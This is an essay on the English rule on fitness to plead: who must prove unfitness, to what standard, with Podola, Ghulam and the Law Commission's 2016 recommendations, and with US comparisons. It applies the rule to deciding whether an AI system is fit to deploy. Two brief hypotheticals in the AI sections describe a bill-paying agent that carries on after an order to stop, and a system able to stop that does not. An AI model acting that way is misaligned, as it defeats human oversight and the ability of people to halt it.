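# Who must prove an AI system fit to act: what the English rule on fitness to plead implies

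## Fitness to plead and the burden of proof: background

Fitness to plead is a defendant's capacity to understand a criminal trial and take part in it. Courts in England and Wales assume that every defendant is fit, so whoever alleges unfitness must prove it. The prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, but the defence need only show that it is more likely than not. Some descriptions of the rule wrongly put the burden on whoever asserts fitness, which would change the outcome in a close case.

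A similar problem arises before anyone deploys an AI system for a job that requires certain abilities. Somebody has to decide whether the system is fit to act, and has to know what to do if the evidence doesn't settle the question. The English rule is an old and fairly precise answer to a problem of this kind, though it concerns people and has a different purpose. How much of it applies to AI systems depends on its details and the reasons for them.

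### What happens to an unfit defendant

The Law Commission is the public body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales. Its report *Unfitness to Plead* (2016) describes causes of unfitness ranging from mental illness and learning disability to communication impairments. Some of these causes come and go. In each case a trial would be unfair because the defendant could not properly answer the accusation.

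In the Crown Court, where juries try serious cases, the *Criminal Procedure (Insanity) Act 1964* sets the procedure for deciding fitness to plead. Magistrates' courts, which deal with lesser offences, have different and more limited arrangements. Either side or the judge may raise the question of fitness. The judge decides it without a jury, and can find the defendant unfit only on the evidence of at least two doctors, one of whom must be officially approved as a specialist in mental disorder. A finding of fitness needs no medical evidence. The judge normally decides the question as soon as it arises, but may wait until the defence case opens if that is in the defendant's interests. 25 Bedford Row's *Fitness to Plead* explains that the usual reason for waiting is that the prosecution evidence may be so weak that the case collapses before fitness needs to be decided.

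If the judge finds the defendant unfit, the ordinary trial stops. Under section 4A of the *Criminal Procedure (Insanity) Act 1964*, a jury then decides only whether the defendant did the act the prosecution alleges. A person appointed by the court puts the defence case. If the jurors are not sure that the defendant did it, they acquit, as they would after a full trial.

The jury mostly does not consider the defendant's state of mind. 25 Bedford Row describes a 2024 appeal, *Goldsmith*, about possessing drugs with intent to supply. The prosecution had to prove possession, including that the defendant knew the item was there. It did not have to prove intent to supply, and the jury could not consider intent even where text messages or a stock of small wraps pointed to it. The jury can consider self-defence only if there is objective evidence for it, such as CCTV or an independent witness.

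A finding that the defendant did the act is not a conviction, and the court cannot punish the defendant. It can make a hospital order, order supervision in the community, or release the person without conditions (an absolute discharge). In *R v David Wood*, a judgment on the National Archives site, the court was satisfied that an unfit man had started a fire. The medical experts had ruled out a hospital order, which left supervision for up to two years or an absolute discharge, and the judges provisionally preferred supervision. If a defendant recovers while in hospital under a restriction order, the Secretary of State can send the case back for trial.

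Defendants therefore sometimes have good reason to oppose a finding of unfitness, even though the procedure exists to protect them. If found unfit, they lose control of their defence, some defences become narrower, and they may end up in hospital. So a prosecutor might allege unfitness against a defendant who wants a trial.

### The Pritchard criteria

The test for fitness dates from the 1836 trial of Pritchard, which Brown (2019) describes in *Unfitness to plead in England and Wales*. Pritchard, who was deaf and did not speak, faced a capital charge of bestiality. English courts had long divided silent defendants into two groups. Defendants who could answer but refused were "mute of malice", and their gaolers starved them and pressed them under heavy stones until they gave in or died. Those who could not answer were "mute by the visitation of God", and the courts excused them from trial.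 The court found Pritchard mute by visitation, but he then managed to indicate "not guilty" with a sign, and the jury decided that he could plead.

The judge, Baron Alderson, thought the ability to enter a plea was not enough. He asked the jury whether Pritchard was also "of sufficient intellect to comprehend the course of proceedings on the trial", so that he could object to jurors, follow the details of the evidence and make a proper defence. The jury found him unfit, and the authorities detained him indefinitely.

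Later judges adapted Alderson's questions to the modern trial. In the version that courts now favour, which the Law Commission takes from a case of 2003, a defendant must be able to do all of the following:

- understand the charge;
- decide whether to plead guilty or not guilty;
- use the right to object to a juror;
- give instructions to a lawyer;
- follow what happens in court;
- give evidence in their own defence.

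A defendant who cannot do one of these things is unfit, even if they can do all the others. Giving evidence includes answering questions from the other side. In *Vinnell*, a 2024 appeal that 25 Bedford Row also describe, the defendant could not cope with cross-examination, so the trial judge forbade the prosecution to cross-examine him so that the trial could go ahead. The Court of Appeal rejected this solution and held that he was unfit.

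The Law Commission thinks the criteria give too much weight to intellect. A defendant with severe delusions may fully understand the charge and the evidence but still not be well enough to make decisions about the case. The Commission would prefer a test of whether the defendant can participate effectively, but the Pritchard criteria still apply.

### Presumption, burden and standard

Rules about proof combine four ideas that people often confuse. A dispute over a rented flat shows how they differ. Suppose a tenant has moved out, the carpet has a stain, and the landlord wants to keep £200 of the deposit. An adjudicator has to decide whether the landlord can keep the money.

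The adjudicator begins by treating the deposit as the tenant's. This is a presumption, a claim that a decision-maker takes as true until somebody proves the contrary. It determines the result if nobody produces evidence, but it is not itself evidence of the flat's condition.

The landlord has to prove that the tenant made the stain. Lawyers call this duty the legal burden or, according to a Lexis+ practice note, the persuasive burden. Whoever bears it loses if the proof fails. If the photographs are blurred and the two accounts are equally believable, the landlord does not get the £200.

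A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how sure the adjudicator must be. The civil standard is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. An adjudicator who thought it 70 per cent likely that the tenant made the stain would find for the landlord. Under the criminal standard, beyond reasonable doubt, the same evidence would lead the adjudicator to find for the tenant, because 70 per cent is much too low for the adjudicator to be sure.

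Now the tenant suggests that water came through the ceiling from the flat above. The adjudicator cannot investigate every possibility, so the tenant has to produce some evidence, perhaps a dated photograph of a damp ceiling, before the landlord has to answer the point. This is an evidential burden, a duty to produce enough evidence to get an issue considered. It is much lighter than the legal burden. The tenant never has to prove that the ceiling leaked. Once the tenant has produced the photograph, the landlord must still prove that the tenant did the damage.

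Nobody can say what percentage would count as "sure". Michael Zander, a legal scholar, records the law's refusal to use percentages, and finds in *Reasonable doubt?* (2026) that the direction judges give to juries has stayed much the same for decades. McKeown, Keane and Stares, in *Are you sure?*, report a survey that points to a serious risk that jurors take "sure" to mean "absolutely certain", a stricter standard than judges intend. A judge decides fitness to plead, however, and presumably knows that "sure" does not require absolute certainty.

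The presumption of fitness works much like the presumption about the deposit. The Law Commission classes it as a "presumption without basic facts", meaning that nobody has to establish anything first to benefit from it. The need for evidence from two doctors somewhat resembles an evidential burden, because the court cannot find a defendant unfit without it. But the judge must examine the doctors' reports and may reject them.

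### Who must prove what

The present rule, as the Law Commission sets it out, fits in a small table.

| Who raises the issue | Who must prove what | Standard of proof | Result if the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody has to prove anything | None | The court treats the defendant as fit |
| The defence | The defence must prove unfitness | Balance of probabilities | The court treats the defendant as fit |
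| The prosecution | The prosecution must prove unfitness | Beyond reasonable doubt | The court treats the defendant as fit |
| The court itself | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Where the law is settled, nobody has to prove fitness. The only doubt arises when only the judge raises the issue, because no case decides who then bears the burden. *Halsbury's Laws*, a standard legal encyclopaedia, suggests that the prosecution would have to disprove unfitness, which would amount to proving fitness. The Law Commission argues against that reading.

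It is therefore wrong to describe the rule as a burden on "whoever asserts fitness", although some reputable sources make this mistake. Brown, who is reliable on the history, writes that the prosecution "had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant is fit". *Mental Health*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, is less precise. It states that if the defendant contests the issue, it is "for the prosecution to satisfy the court to the criminal standard", but does not specify what the court must be satisfied of.

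When the defence argues that a defendant is unfit to plead and the prosecutor wants a trial, the defence carries the burden of proof because it is asking the court to depart from the ordinary course. Readers may assume the burden falls on the prosecutor, because prosecutors usually have to prove their case.

Suppose the defence alleges unfitness and the judge, after hearing all the doctors, thinks fitness and unfitness equally likely. Under the real rule the trial goes ahead because the defence has not proved unfitness, whereas under the mistaken version it would stop because the prosecution has not proved fitness.

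The real rule also has a consequence that may surprise people. If the prosecution alleges unfitness and the defendant resists, a judge who thinks the defendant probably unfit, but is not sure, has to reject the allegation. Had the defence made the same allegation on the same evidence, it would have succeeded. So whether a court tries someone who is probably unfit can depend on who spoke up. (The judge also has a duty to keep fitness under review and might take the point up independently, but that leads straight into the part of the law that nobody has settled.)

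The presumption also does not guarantee that people who stand trial or plead guilty are fit. Kate Davies, in *What happens if a defendant having pleaded guilty is later discovered to be unfit*, discusses *Ismael*, a 2024 appeal by a man who had pleaded guilty. The Court of Appeal found that he met none of the Pritchard criteria and did not understand the difference between guilty and not guilty. According to the judgment on the National Archives site, courts had already found him unfit in 2021 and 2022.

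These rules on burden and standard all come from decided cases and legal commentary, not from any Act. In the *Government response to the Law Commission report on 'Unfitness to Plead'* (2023), ministers agreed to put the presumption and the burdens into statute "when parliamentary time allows". According to the Law Commission's project page for *Unfitness to plead*, the government accepted most of the recommendations, but the page lists no Act implementing them.

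### Two standards for an AI system

An AI system is fit to act if it meets the standard for its proposed task. One kind of standard, a competence standard, sets the level of performance required on a defined task. For example, a system that screens chest X-rays might be allowed to miss at most one in a hundred of the tumours that a panel of radiologists finds.

An oversight-readiness standard requires a system to follow instructions, report truthfully, accept correction and stop when someone tells it to. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself. If an agent pays a company's bills, the standard might require it to halt every pending payment on a manager's order and give a true list of the payments it has already sent.

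A system can meet either standard and fail the other. The bill-paying agent could get every amount right but carry on after the order to stop, and an X-ray system could obey every order but be very bad at finding tumours.

The Pritchard criteria look more like an oversight-readiness standard than a competence standard, since they concern taking part in a process that other people run. But they test only ability. A defendant who understands everything and refuses to cooperate is fit to plead, and the old distinction between malice and visitation existed to identify such defendants. An AI system that can stop but does not fails an oversight-readiness standard, so whoever has to prove that a system meets the standard must prove what it will do as well as what it can do. That is likely to be harder than proving ability alone.

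The certifier is whoever decides that a system may go into use, whether a regulator, an auditor or the developer itself. The certifier needs an answer for every row of the table. If nobody raises a doubt, does the system go ahead, as a defendant goes to trial? If somebody does, must they prove the system unfit, or must the developer prove it fit? Is "more likely than not" enough, or must the certifier be sure? The answers may differ between competence and oversight-readiness.

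## What the English courts and the Law Commission have decided

English judges took more than a century to settle who has to prove that a defendant is unfit to plead. The present rule dates from 1959, when the Court of Criminal Appeal chose between two conflicting groups of decisions. Whether the rule is relevant to AI systems depends on the reasons for it. It may be quite relevant if it exists because courts need a default when the evidence doesn't settle the question, but much less so if its purpose is to keep innocent people out of hospital.

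### The conflict before 1959

In *Dyson* (1831), *Turton* (1854) and *Rivett* (1950), whoever claimed that the prisoner was unfit had to prove it. Esther Dyson was a deaf woman accused of murdering her child. The judge referred the jury to the seventeenth-century jurist Matthew Hale, who thought that a prisoner who went mad before entering a plea should stay in prison until the madness passed. Penelope Brown records that the judge asked the jurors whether they were "satisfied" that Dyson lacked the intelligence to understand the proceedings.

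The wording of that question settles a close case in favour of a trial, because a juror who thinks the evidence evenly balanced is not satisfied that the prisoner lacks intelligence. (The burden did not save Dyson from a finding of unfitness. The jury found her insane, and the authorities detained her indefinitely.)

*Ley's Case* (1828), *Davies* (1853) and *Sharp* (1957) supported the opposite view, that the prosecution must prove a prisoner fit. On that view, a doubt that the prosecution cannot remove is enough to stop the trial. Parts of these decisions have lasted. *Davies* expanded the test of fitness to include the ability to instruct a lawyer, and the model jury direction in Queensland Courts' *Fitness for Trial* (2017), a manual for Australian judges, borrows from the summing-up in *Sharp*. By 1959, an English trial judge could find a decision from the previous ten years to support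 either view of who bore the burden of proof.

### Podola

On 13 July 1959 a gunman killed Detective-Sergeant Raymond Purdy in the entrance to a block of flats in West London. The police arrested Guenther Podola, a 30-year-old German-born photographer, who faced a charge that carried the death penalty. His barrister said that Podola could remember nothing from before 17 July, the day after his arrest. The defence said that fear caused by the violence of the arrest had brought on the amnesia, and compared his mind to a railway engine that had lost a carriage and kept going. The prosecution replied that he was faking, for "the strongest motive in the world", according to The Press' *Podola Defence Rests Case* (1959).

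Juries still decided fitness then. The Press, in *Podola to Be Tried* (1959), described a nine-day "trial within a trial" on the amnesia alone. The jurors then took nearly three and a half hours to decide that Podola was fit. His murder trial began the next day and ended within two days in a death sentence.

The trial judge ruled that Podola had to prove his unfitness on the balance of probabilities. *Hysterical Amnesia and Plea in Bar of Trial* (B. J. Brown, 1960) reports that the Home Secretary then referred the question of who bore the burden of proof to the Court of Criminal Appeal, where five judges under Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, upheld the ruling. They declared *Ley's Case*, *Davies* and *Sharp* bad law and followed *Dyson*, *Turton* and *Rivett*.

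Colin Wells, writing in *Criminal Law & Justice Weekly*, sets out three principles from the judgment. "Insanity" here meant unfitness for trial, which was wider than the insanity that excuses a crime. The jury should decide on all the evidence whether it is satisfied that the defendant is insane and so cannot be tried. If the defence alleges insanity and the prosecution disputes it, the defence must prove it on the balance of probabilities. If the prosecution alleges insanity and the defence disputes it, the prosecution must prove it. Under all three principles, someone must prove that the defendant is unfit.

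In deciding who bore the burden of proof, the court relied on a Scottish case with similar facts, *Russell v H.M. Advocate* (1946). Scots lawyers call a claim of unfitness a "plea in bar of trial", because the accused is asking the court not to hold the trial. The Scottish judges held that the accused must always justify such a plea to the satisfaction of the court, not merely of the expert witnesses. On this reasoning, the burden falls on whoever asks the court not to hold the trial, regardless of how many defendants are really unfit or which kind of mistake does more harm.

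The judges also held that amnesia could not make a defendant unfit to plead. In *Regina v Podola*, Lord Parker explained that the test for unfitness did not cover a prisoner who could enter a plea and "understand the case as it proceeds". Podola would therefore have stood trial whoever bore the burden of proof, even if his amnesia had been real. The ruling on that burden has nonetheless governed the defence's position ever since.

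B. J. Brown thought that the real objection to treating amnesia as grounds for unfitness was one of policy. Counsel for the prosecution had warned that every drunk who forgot the night before, and every concussed motorist, would become unfit to plead. Brown replied that few would try it, since a finding of unfitness could at the time mean detention for life, and only a defendant facing the gallows would prefer that. He also objected that the prosecution was assuming these defendants were guilty. The motorist might have driven recklessly because a passenger threatened him and then ran off, but be unable to tell the court because he could not remember it.

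This fear of false claims affects how wide the test of fitness should be. It would also be an obvious reason to make defendants prove their claims, but on the burden of proof the court took a simpler argument from *Russell*, based on which party was asking for what.

The Attorney-General, who had appeared for the prosecution in the appeal, refused to let Podola's case go to the House of Lords, and Podola was hanged that November. The Spectator (1959) called the refusal particularly unfortunate because the case raised so many points of public importance.

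### When the prosecution alleges unfitness

Prosecutors have sometimes wanted a finding of unfitness more than the defence did. In *Roberts* (1953), a deaf man was charged with murder, and his lawyers thought they could win an acquittal. The prosecution insisted that the court decide his fitness first. If the court had found him unfit, he would have been detained indefinitely without anyone testing the evidence against him.

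The judge, Mr Justice Devlin, refused. His reasons, quoted in a later appeal, *R v Burles*, were that the authorities might detain an innocent man as a patient at Broadmoor, the secure hospital, and that the police might assume they had their culprit and stop looking for the real one. But in *Beynon* (1957) another judge held that fitness had to be decided first. The 1964 Act introduced a power to postpone the question until the defence case opens, which now deals with Devlin's worry in most cases.

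*Podola* put the burden of proof on the prosecution when the prosecution alleges unfitness, but left some doubt about the standard. In 1960 B. J. Brown wrote that it was "probably" the ordinary criminal standard. It is now settled that the prosecution must prove unfitness beyond reasonable doubt, and the Law Commission cites a 1968 case for this rule.

In *Regina v Robertson* (1968), the defendant fully understood the proceedings but had delusions that might at any moment have led him to act against his own interests. A court had found him unfit before he could enter a plea, and he appealed because he wanted a trial. The Court of Appeal agreed that he was fit. Lord Parker, presiding, said that the delusions should not deprive him of his "right of being tried".

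Lord Parker used that phrase about the test of fitness, but it helps to explain why a prosecutor who alleges unfitness might need stronger proof than a defendant who does. The prosecutor may be trying to take away the defendant's trial, whereas the defendant is choosing to give it up.

### What the judge must do

The judge cannot simply wait for one side to prove its case on fitness. In *Dashwood* (1942), the Court of Criminal Appeal said that a court acts on information about a defendant's mental state from any source, including a prison doctor. The judge in *Beynon* held that a court that knows of a problem with the defendant's fitness must have the question tried even if neither side asks. In *Regina v Smith* (1966), the Supreme Court of Papua New Guinea quoted both statements to support the judge's own investigation of a defendant's fitness.

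English judges must now also keep the defendant's fitness under review throughout and raise any concern with the defence lawyers. The Law Commission traces this duty to appeals in 2006 and 2009. A defendant's fitness can change within days, so the presumption of fitness does not relieve the court of this duty.

The Court of Appeal's *R v Ghulam* (2009) deals with what a judge needs before deciding whether a defendant is fit to plead. Habib Ghulam was on trial for burglary at the home of a woman he had had a relationship with. He suffered from anxiety and depression, and drank heavily. On the first day, his barrister produced a letter in which a trainee psychiatrist wrote that a trial would make Ghulam's health worse. The judge refused to postpone the case. Ghulam gave instructions about whether to object to a juror, and later gave evidence in his own defence.

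When the judge had almost finished summing up, the barrister produced a second letter from the same doctor, who wrote that Ghulam could not object to jurors, instruct his lawyers, follow the trial or give evidence. The judge, who had just watched Ghulam do several of these things, refused to discharge the jury, and it convicted Ghulam.

On appeal the argument turned on the requirement for two doctors. As worded, the 1964 Act forbids a judge to decide the question of fitness at all without evidence from two doctors, and only one had written. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that the requirement applies only to a finding of unfitness. It gave two reasons:

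- If a finding of fitness also needed two doctors, anybody could halt a trial by making a poorly supported claim, and the court would have to find psychiatrists to confirm that nothing was wrong.
- A finding of unfitness can lead to compulsory detention in hospital, so Parliament had good reason to demand substantial medical evidence for it. A finding of fitness has no such result.

The judges added that both doctors should agree that the defendant is unfit. They found it hard to believe that Parliament would let a general practitioner's opinion prevail over that of a consultant psychiatrist who thought the defendant fit.

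These reasons explain better than anything in *Podola* why the two findings need different evidence. One concerns the resources needed to check every claim, and the other concerns the harm that a wrong finding of unfitness can do. The outcome also depended on the quality of the evidence. During the trial for which he was supposedly unfit, Ghulam had already done much of what the doctor said he could not do. People who assess an AI system before deployment seldom have such direct evidence, because the system has not yet done the job.

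In *Walls* (2011) the Court of Appeal went further and said that, except in clear cases, judges must examine the medical evidence rigorously and reach their own conclusion, even when the doctors agree. They should also first consider whether changes to how the trial is run would let the defendant cope. According to 25 Bedford Row, Walls had a low IQ and hearing difficulties, and a jury had convicted him of sexually assaulting a child. His lawyers had seen no problem with his fitness. A psychiatrist who met him after the sentence thought he had been unfit all along, but the court rejected this opinion because the psychiatrist had not addressed the Pritchard criteria.

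In *R v Orr* (2016), the Court of Appeal applied the same requirement to a defendant who became unable to face cross-examination during his trial. It found that the trial judge had not examined the Pritchard criteria rigorously enough.

### The challenge in Davison and Hopkinson

In *Davison and Hopkinson* (2013), an unreported case that the Law Commission describes, Mr Justice Andrew Smith asked why either side should have a burden of proof if the court has to reach its own conclusion. He thought that the textbook statements about burden and standard "do not engage with" *Walls*. He argued that a defence barrister who tells the judge that a client may be unfit is carrying out a duty to the court rather than making an application that the barrister must then prove. In his view, the European Convention on Human Rights requires the court "to satisfy itself that the trial can properly proceed".

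On that approach the court must be satisfied that the defendant is fit, much as under the cases that *Podola* rejected. If two psychiatrists disagreed and the judge could not choose between them, the judge would probably have to stop the trial, whereas under *Podola* it would go ahead.

The Law Commission rejected this view. It argued that a finding of unfitness severely restricts the defendant's autonomy and halts the ordinary prosecution. A court should take such a serious step only after one side has argued for it and the other has had the chance to challenge it.

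This is a good reason for having somebody make the case for unfitness. It is a weaker reason for making the defence lose when the evidence is evenly balanced, because two sides can argue just as hard under a rule that favours the defendant in a tie. It also doesn't address Smith's worry about a defendant whose lawyers are unsure and who may be too ill to help them. The Commission responds to that worry better when it emphasises the court's own power to investigate.

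### The Law Commission's recommendations

The Law Commission wanted Parliament to put the presumption of fitness into an Act, to match the presumption of mental capacity that already applies in civil cases. Respondents to its consultation supported this almost unanimously for adults, and many thought any other starting point would be unworkable. A clinical psychologist warned that courts might wrongly assume deaf defendants could cope.

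There was less agreement about children. A committee of district judges saw "much attraction" in reversing the presumption for very young defendants, so that a court would presume them unfit until someone showed otherwise. A child psychiatrist opposed presuming anyone fit. The Commission had some sympathy with a reversal for the youngest, but rejected it as unworkable, chiefly because of the resources needed to check each case in full. It kept the presumption of fitness even though unfitness is common among young defendants, and proposed screening every defendant aged 10 to 17 for difficulties in taking part.

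The Commission also recommended requiring both sides and the court to keep fitness under review and to raise any concern promptly. The court would be able to order its own investigation. Where one side alleges unfitness, the burdens and standards of proof would stay as they are.

In the remaining case, only the court raises the issue. The Commission expected this to be rare, because it would require two expert reports, at least one suggesting unfitness, while both the prosecution and the defence maintained that the defendant was fit. The most likely explanation would be that the defendant had refused to let the defence lawyers pursue the point.

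In paragraph 4.22 of its report, the Commission made two objections to the suggestion in *Halsbury's Laws* that the prosecution should then have to prove the defendant fit. First, both sides would be arguing for fitness, so nobody would argue that the defendant was unfit. Second, a party that fails to discharge a burden of proof normally loses on that point, so if the prosecution failed to prove fitness, the judge might have to find the defendant unfit.

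The second objection is clearer with numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that being sure means being at least 95 per cent confident, and that after hearing the experts the judge thinks the defendant is 80 per cent likely to be fit. The prosecution has not proved fitness to the criminal standard, so the judge would have to find the defendant unfit, even though the chance of unfitness is only 20 per cent. At that threshold, any chance of unfitness above 5 per cent would be enough to stop the trial.

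| Chance that the defendant is unfit | Defence alleges unfitness | Prosecution alleges unfitness | Court raises it, under *Halsbury's* | Court raises it, under the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Trial | Trial | Trial | Trial |
| 20% | Trial | Trial | No trial | Trial |
| 60% | No trial | Trial | No trial | No trial |
| 97% | No trial | No trial | No trial | No trial |

A further problem for the *Halsbury's* reading is that, under *Ghulam*, a judge cannot find a defendant unfit unless two doctors support that finding. If the two doctors disagreed and the prosecution failed to prove fitness, the judge would have no lawful basis for finding the defendant either fit or unfit.

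The Commission's solution was to make the prosecution, which had been arguing for fitness, prove unfitness on the court's behalf. It chose the balance of probabilities as the standard because the court would be acting to protect a defendant who could not pursue the point alone, and the criminal standard would make that protection too hard to get. The arrangement is unusual, but it lets the judge hear argument on both sides and avoids the result in the second row of the table.

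The Law Commission's argument in paragraph 4.22 concerns only cases in which the court itself raises the issue of fitness. Its second objection depends on requiring the prosecution to prove fitness to a standard of near certainty. If the prosecution had to prove fitness only on the balance of probabilities, it would succeed when the defendant was 80 per cent likely to be fit, and the trial would go ahead. A rule requiring proof of fitness would then differ from one requiring proof of unfitness only when the two were equally likely.

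That combination would have the same effect for AI. If a developer had to prove a system fit beyond reasonable doubt, a certifier who thought it 80 per cent likely to be fit would have to refuse it. The Commission regards the equivalent result in court as a defect because the defendant would lose an ordinary trial without good evidence of unfitness. Refusing an AI system would not deprive it of a trial, so an objection to the refusal would need another basis, such as the good the system would have done.

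### The government's response

In October 2023 the UK Government accepted all these recommendations on presumption, review and burden. Ministers described the presumption as "already the status quo" and said that most people consulted recognised the proposed burdens as current practice. That is accurate when one side raises the issue of fitness, but not when the court raises it, because the Commission had found no decided case on that situation and had recommended something new.

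No Act appears to have followed, so the rules on the burden of proof still come from *Podola* and *Robertson*. It is still unsettled who bears the burden when only the court raises the issue.

### Errors in later accounts

Writers have reversed this rule several times, perhaps because "fit" and "unfit" look so similar. Penelope Brown writes in her history that a prosecutor who raises unfitness must prove the defendant fit. This cannot be right, because that proof would defeat the prosecutor's own claim. She also attributes the burdens of proof to the 1964 Act, but the relevant section, which the Court of Appeal sets out in full in *Ghulam*, contains nothing about who must prove what. It allows the question to arise "at the instance of the defence or otherwise". Finally, she treats the suggestion in *Halsbury's* about cases where the court raises the question as if it were settled law.

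The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, made a different mistake in 1959. It quoted Podola's trial judge as telling the jury that the defence had to prove the loss of memory "beyond all reasonable doubt but not on the balance of probabilities". B. J. Brown records the opposite ruling, which the Court of Criminal Appeal upheld. The reporter, or someone who handled the report on its way to New Zealand, probably swapped the two standards.

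Queensland Courts raise a more serious doubt in their manual, which calls the English difference in standards unsatisfactory and cites the Australian case *Re Walton* (1992). According to that criticism, *Podola* mentions proof beyond reasonable doubt because the prosecution had undertaken to prove that the defendant was fit. If so, later courts turned a remark about proving fitness into a rule about proving unfitness.

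The criticism may well be right about where the words came from. The principles that 25 Bedford Row draw from *Podola* give no standard of proof for the prosecution, and B. J. Brown's "probably" suggests that Brown, a careful reader, had not found one there in 1960 either. But the criticism does not affect the burden of proof, because the third principle requires a prosecutor who alleges insanity to establish it. *Robertson* also remains separate authority for the criminal standard, so at most the criticism leaves the English rule on the prosecution's standard with one good authority instead of two.

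The manual also contains a slip. It prefers the view of some Australian judges that neither side bears a burden, and explains that a jury should then ask whether the defendant is probably unfit. But the next paragraph requires the jury to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities before finding the defendant "fit for trial", which would reverse the result when the evidence is evenly balanced.

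### Why the burdens and standards differ

In *Podola* the judges explained the burden by adopting the Scottish view that whoever asks a court not to hold a trial must justify the request. In *Ghulam* the court later raised the practical point about unsupported claims and the concern about detention, but as reasons for requiring evidence from two doctors. More than fifty years after *Podola*, the Law Commission added the argument that one side should have to make the case for unfitness so that the other can attack it.

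The difference in standards has a weaker foundation. Under the second *Podola* principle, the defence must meet the civil standard "as in other criminal cases" where it bears a burden, and B. J. Brown expected the prosecution's standard to follow ordinary criminal practice too. So the difference seems to have come from general criminal practice rather than from any argument specific to fitness. Lord Parker's "right of being tried" and Devlin's fear of detaining the innocent can both help to justify the difference, but Lord Parker was defining fitness and Devlin was deciding when to consider it.

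A developer is neither a prosecutor nor a defendant, so habits of that kind give a certifier no reason to choose one standard over another. The Scottish argument about burden transfers more easily, but its effect depends on the default. A defendant goes to trial unless someone asks otherwise, so the person who wants to prevent the trial has to prove unfitness. A new AI system stays out of use by default, so the person asking for a change is the developer who wants to deploy it.

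## How other countries allocate the burden

Some American courts make the prosecution prove that the defendant is fit, a rule that some writers wrongly attribute to England. Canada and Scotland have rules similar to England's but apply the same standard of proof to every party, and some Australian judges think that neither side should bear a burden. The English rule is therefore one of several options, and judges elsewhere have given reasons for choosing differently.

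### DiGilio and its two arguments

American lawyers say "competent to stand trial" where English lawyers say "fit to plead". Under a 1960 Supreme Court decision, federal defendants are fit if they can discuss the case rationally with a lawyer and understand the proceedings both rationally and factually.

Vernia (1992), in *The Burden of Proving Competence to Stand Trial*, traces the American dispute about the burden to *United States v. DiGilio* (1976), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeal court whose region includes New Jersey. The FBI was investigating John DiGilio there, and through intermediaries he paid the fiancé of a typist in its Newark office for copies of the files about him.

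Before the trial, DiGilio's lawyers argued that he was unfit. Substantial evidence indicated that injuries had damaged his brain and left him with a severe intellectual impairment. After a hearing of more than a week, the trial judge ruled that DiGilio had to prove his unfitness on the balance of probabilities, and found him fit. A jury then convicted him.

The federal statute of the time did not specify who bore the burden. The appeal judges decided that the government did, and gave two main arguments, which Vernia calls the contradiction argument and the equipoise argument.

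The contradiction argument starts from *Pate v. Robinson* (1966), in which the Supreme Court held that a defendant who may be unfit cannot knowingly give up the right to a hearing on fitness. The Third Circuit thought that expecting such a defendant to produce the evidence of unfitness was equally contradictory. Someone too confused to follow a trial may also be unable to tell a lawyer about the head injury that would explain the confusion.

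The equipoise argument is about who should lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. The judges accepted that such cases are rare and that the burden of proof matters only in them. Deciding who bears the burden therefore means deciding whether to try a defendant who seems as likely to be unfit as fit. The judges thought it fundamentally unfair to try an unfit person, so they decided that the trial should not go ahead when the evidence is evenly balanced.

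They also worried that if defendants had to prove unfitness before trial, their lawyers might keep quiet, hope for an acquittal, and raise the issue only after a conviction. The government already seemed to bear the burden when the issue first arose after trial.

DiGilio's lawyers wanted the government to prove fitness beyond reasonable doubt. The court refused, because fitness is not part of the offence, and required proof on the balance of probabilities instead. The Law Commission's second objection to making the prosecution prove fitness depended on the criminal standard, so it does not apply to this rule. The court also let trial judges decide who must produce evidence first, so the defence could still bear an evidential burden.

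The contradiction argument is weak when a company bears the burden, because the developer can test its AI system and the system does not have to gather evidence of its own unfitness. The equipoise argument applies more easily to AI, since a certifier also has to decide what to do when the evidence for and against a system is equally strong. But the Third Circuit relied on the unfairness of trying an unfit person, so a certifier would need another reason to reach the same answer.

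### Medina and Cooper

State courts divided over *DiGilio*. Vernia records that courts in Illinois, North Dakota and Massachusetts followed it, while those in Iowa and Georgia left the burden on the defendant. In Ohio, a panel of three judges produced three different opinions.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered who must prove fitness or unfitness in *Medina v. California* (1992). California presumes that defendants are fit, and anyone who claims that a defendant is unfit must prove it on the balance of probabilities. Teofilo Medina had killed three people during a series of robberies. At the hearing on his fitness, he kicked over the defence table. One psychiatrist thought him unfit, while another psychiatrist and a psychologist thought him fit. The jury found him fit, and he was later sentenced to death.

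The justices upheld California's rule by seven votes to two. The majority found no settled tradition about the burden, and cited some of the same conflicting English cases that the court in *Podola* had to choose between. They answered the contradiction argument by saying that a defendant at a fitness hearing has a lawyer, who is well placed to see whether the client can help with the defence. They added that the burden matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced. They held that once a state has provided a fair way to test fitness, the Constitution does not require it to persuade the jury that the defendant is fit.

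The point about the lawyer answers much of the contradiction argument, though a lawyer may still not learn of a medical history that the client cannot describe. The rarity of ties limits the damage a bad rule for them can do, but it does not answer the equipoise argument, because one side must still lose each tie. Justice Blackmun noted in dissent that Medina's jury might have been entirely undecided.

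Justice O'Connor agreed with the result for a more practical reason. If the government must prove fitness, an inconclusive psychiatric examination helps the defence, so the defendant has less reason to cooperate with the psychiatrist or to put forward relatives who know about the illness. Blackmun thought the state had better access to evidence. According to Smith's *Competency on Trial*, he argued that the state holds the defendant in custody and has the resources to arrange the examinations it needs.

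Both justices considered who can get the evidence and who might withhold it. The answer is mixed for a defendant, but the developer of a new AI system usually controls both the system and the early test results. O'Connor's argument would therefore favour making the developer prove fitness.

Under *Medina*, states may require the defendant to prove unfitness or the prosecution to prove fitness. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that reasonable people may disagree about whether it is wise to put the burden on the defendant.

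California's rule also applies to prosecutors. Vernia describes *In re Bye* (1981), in which a defendant facing a minor charge wanted a trial, but the prosecutor persuaded a jury that the defendant was unfit. The defendant argued on appeal that the balance of probabilities was too low a standard, and lost. An English prosecutor would have had to prove unfitness beyond reasonable doubt.

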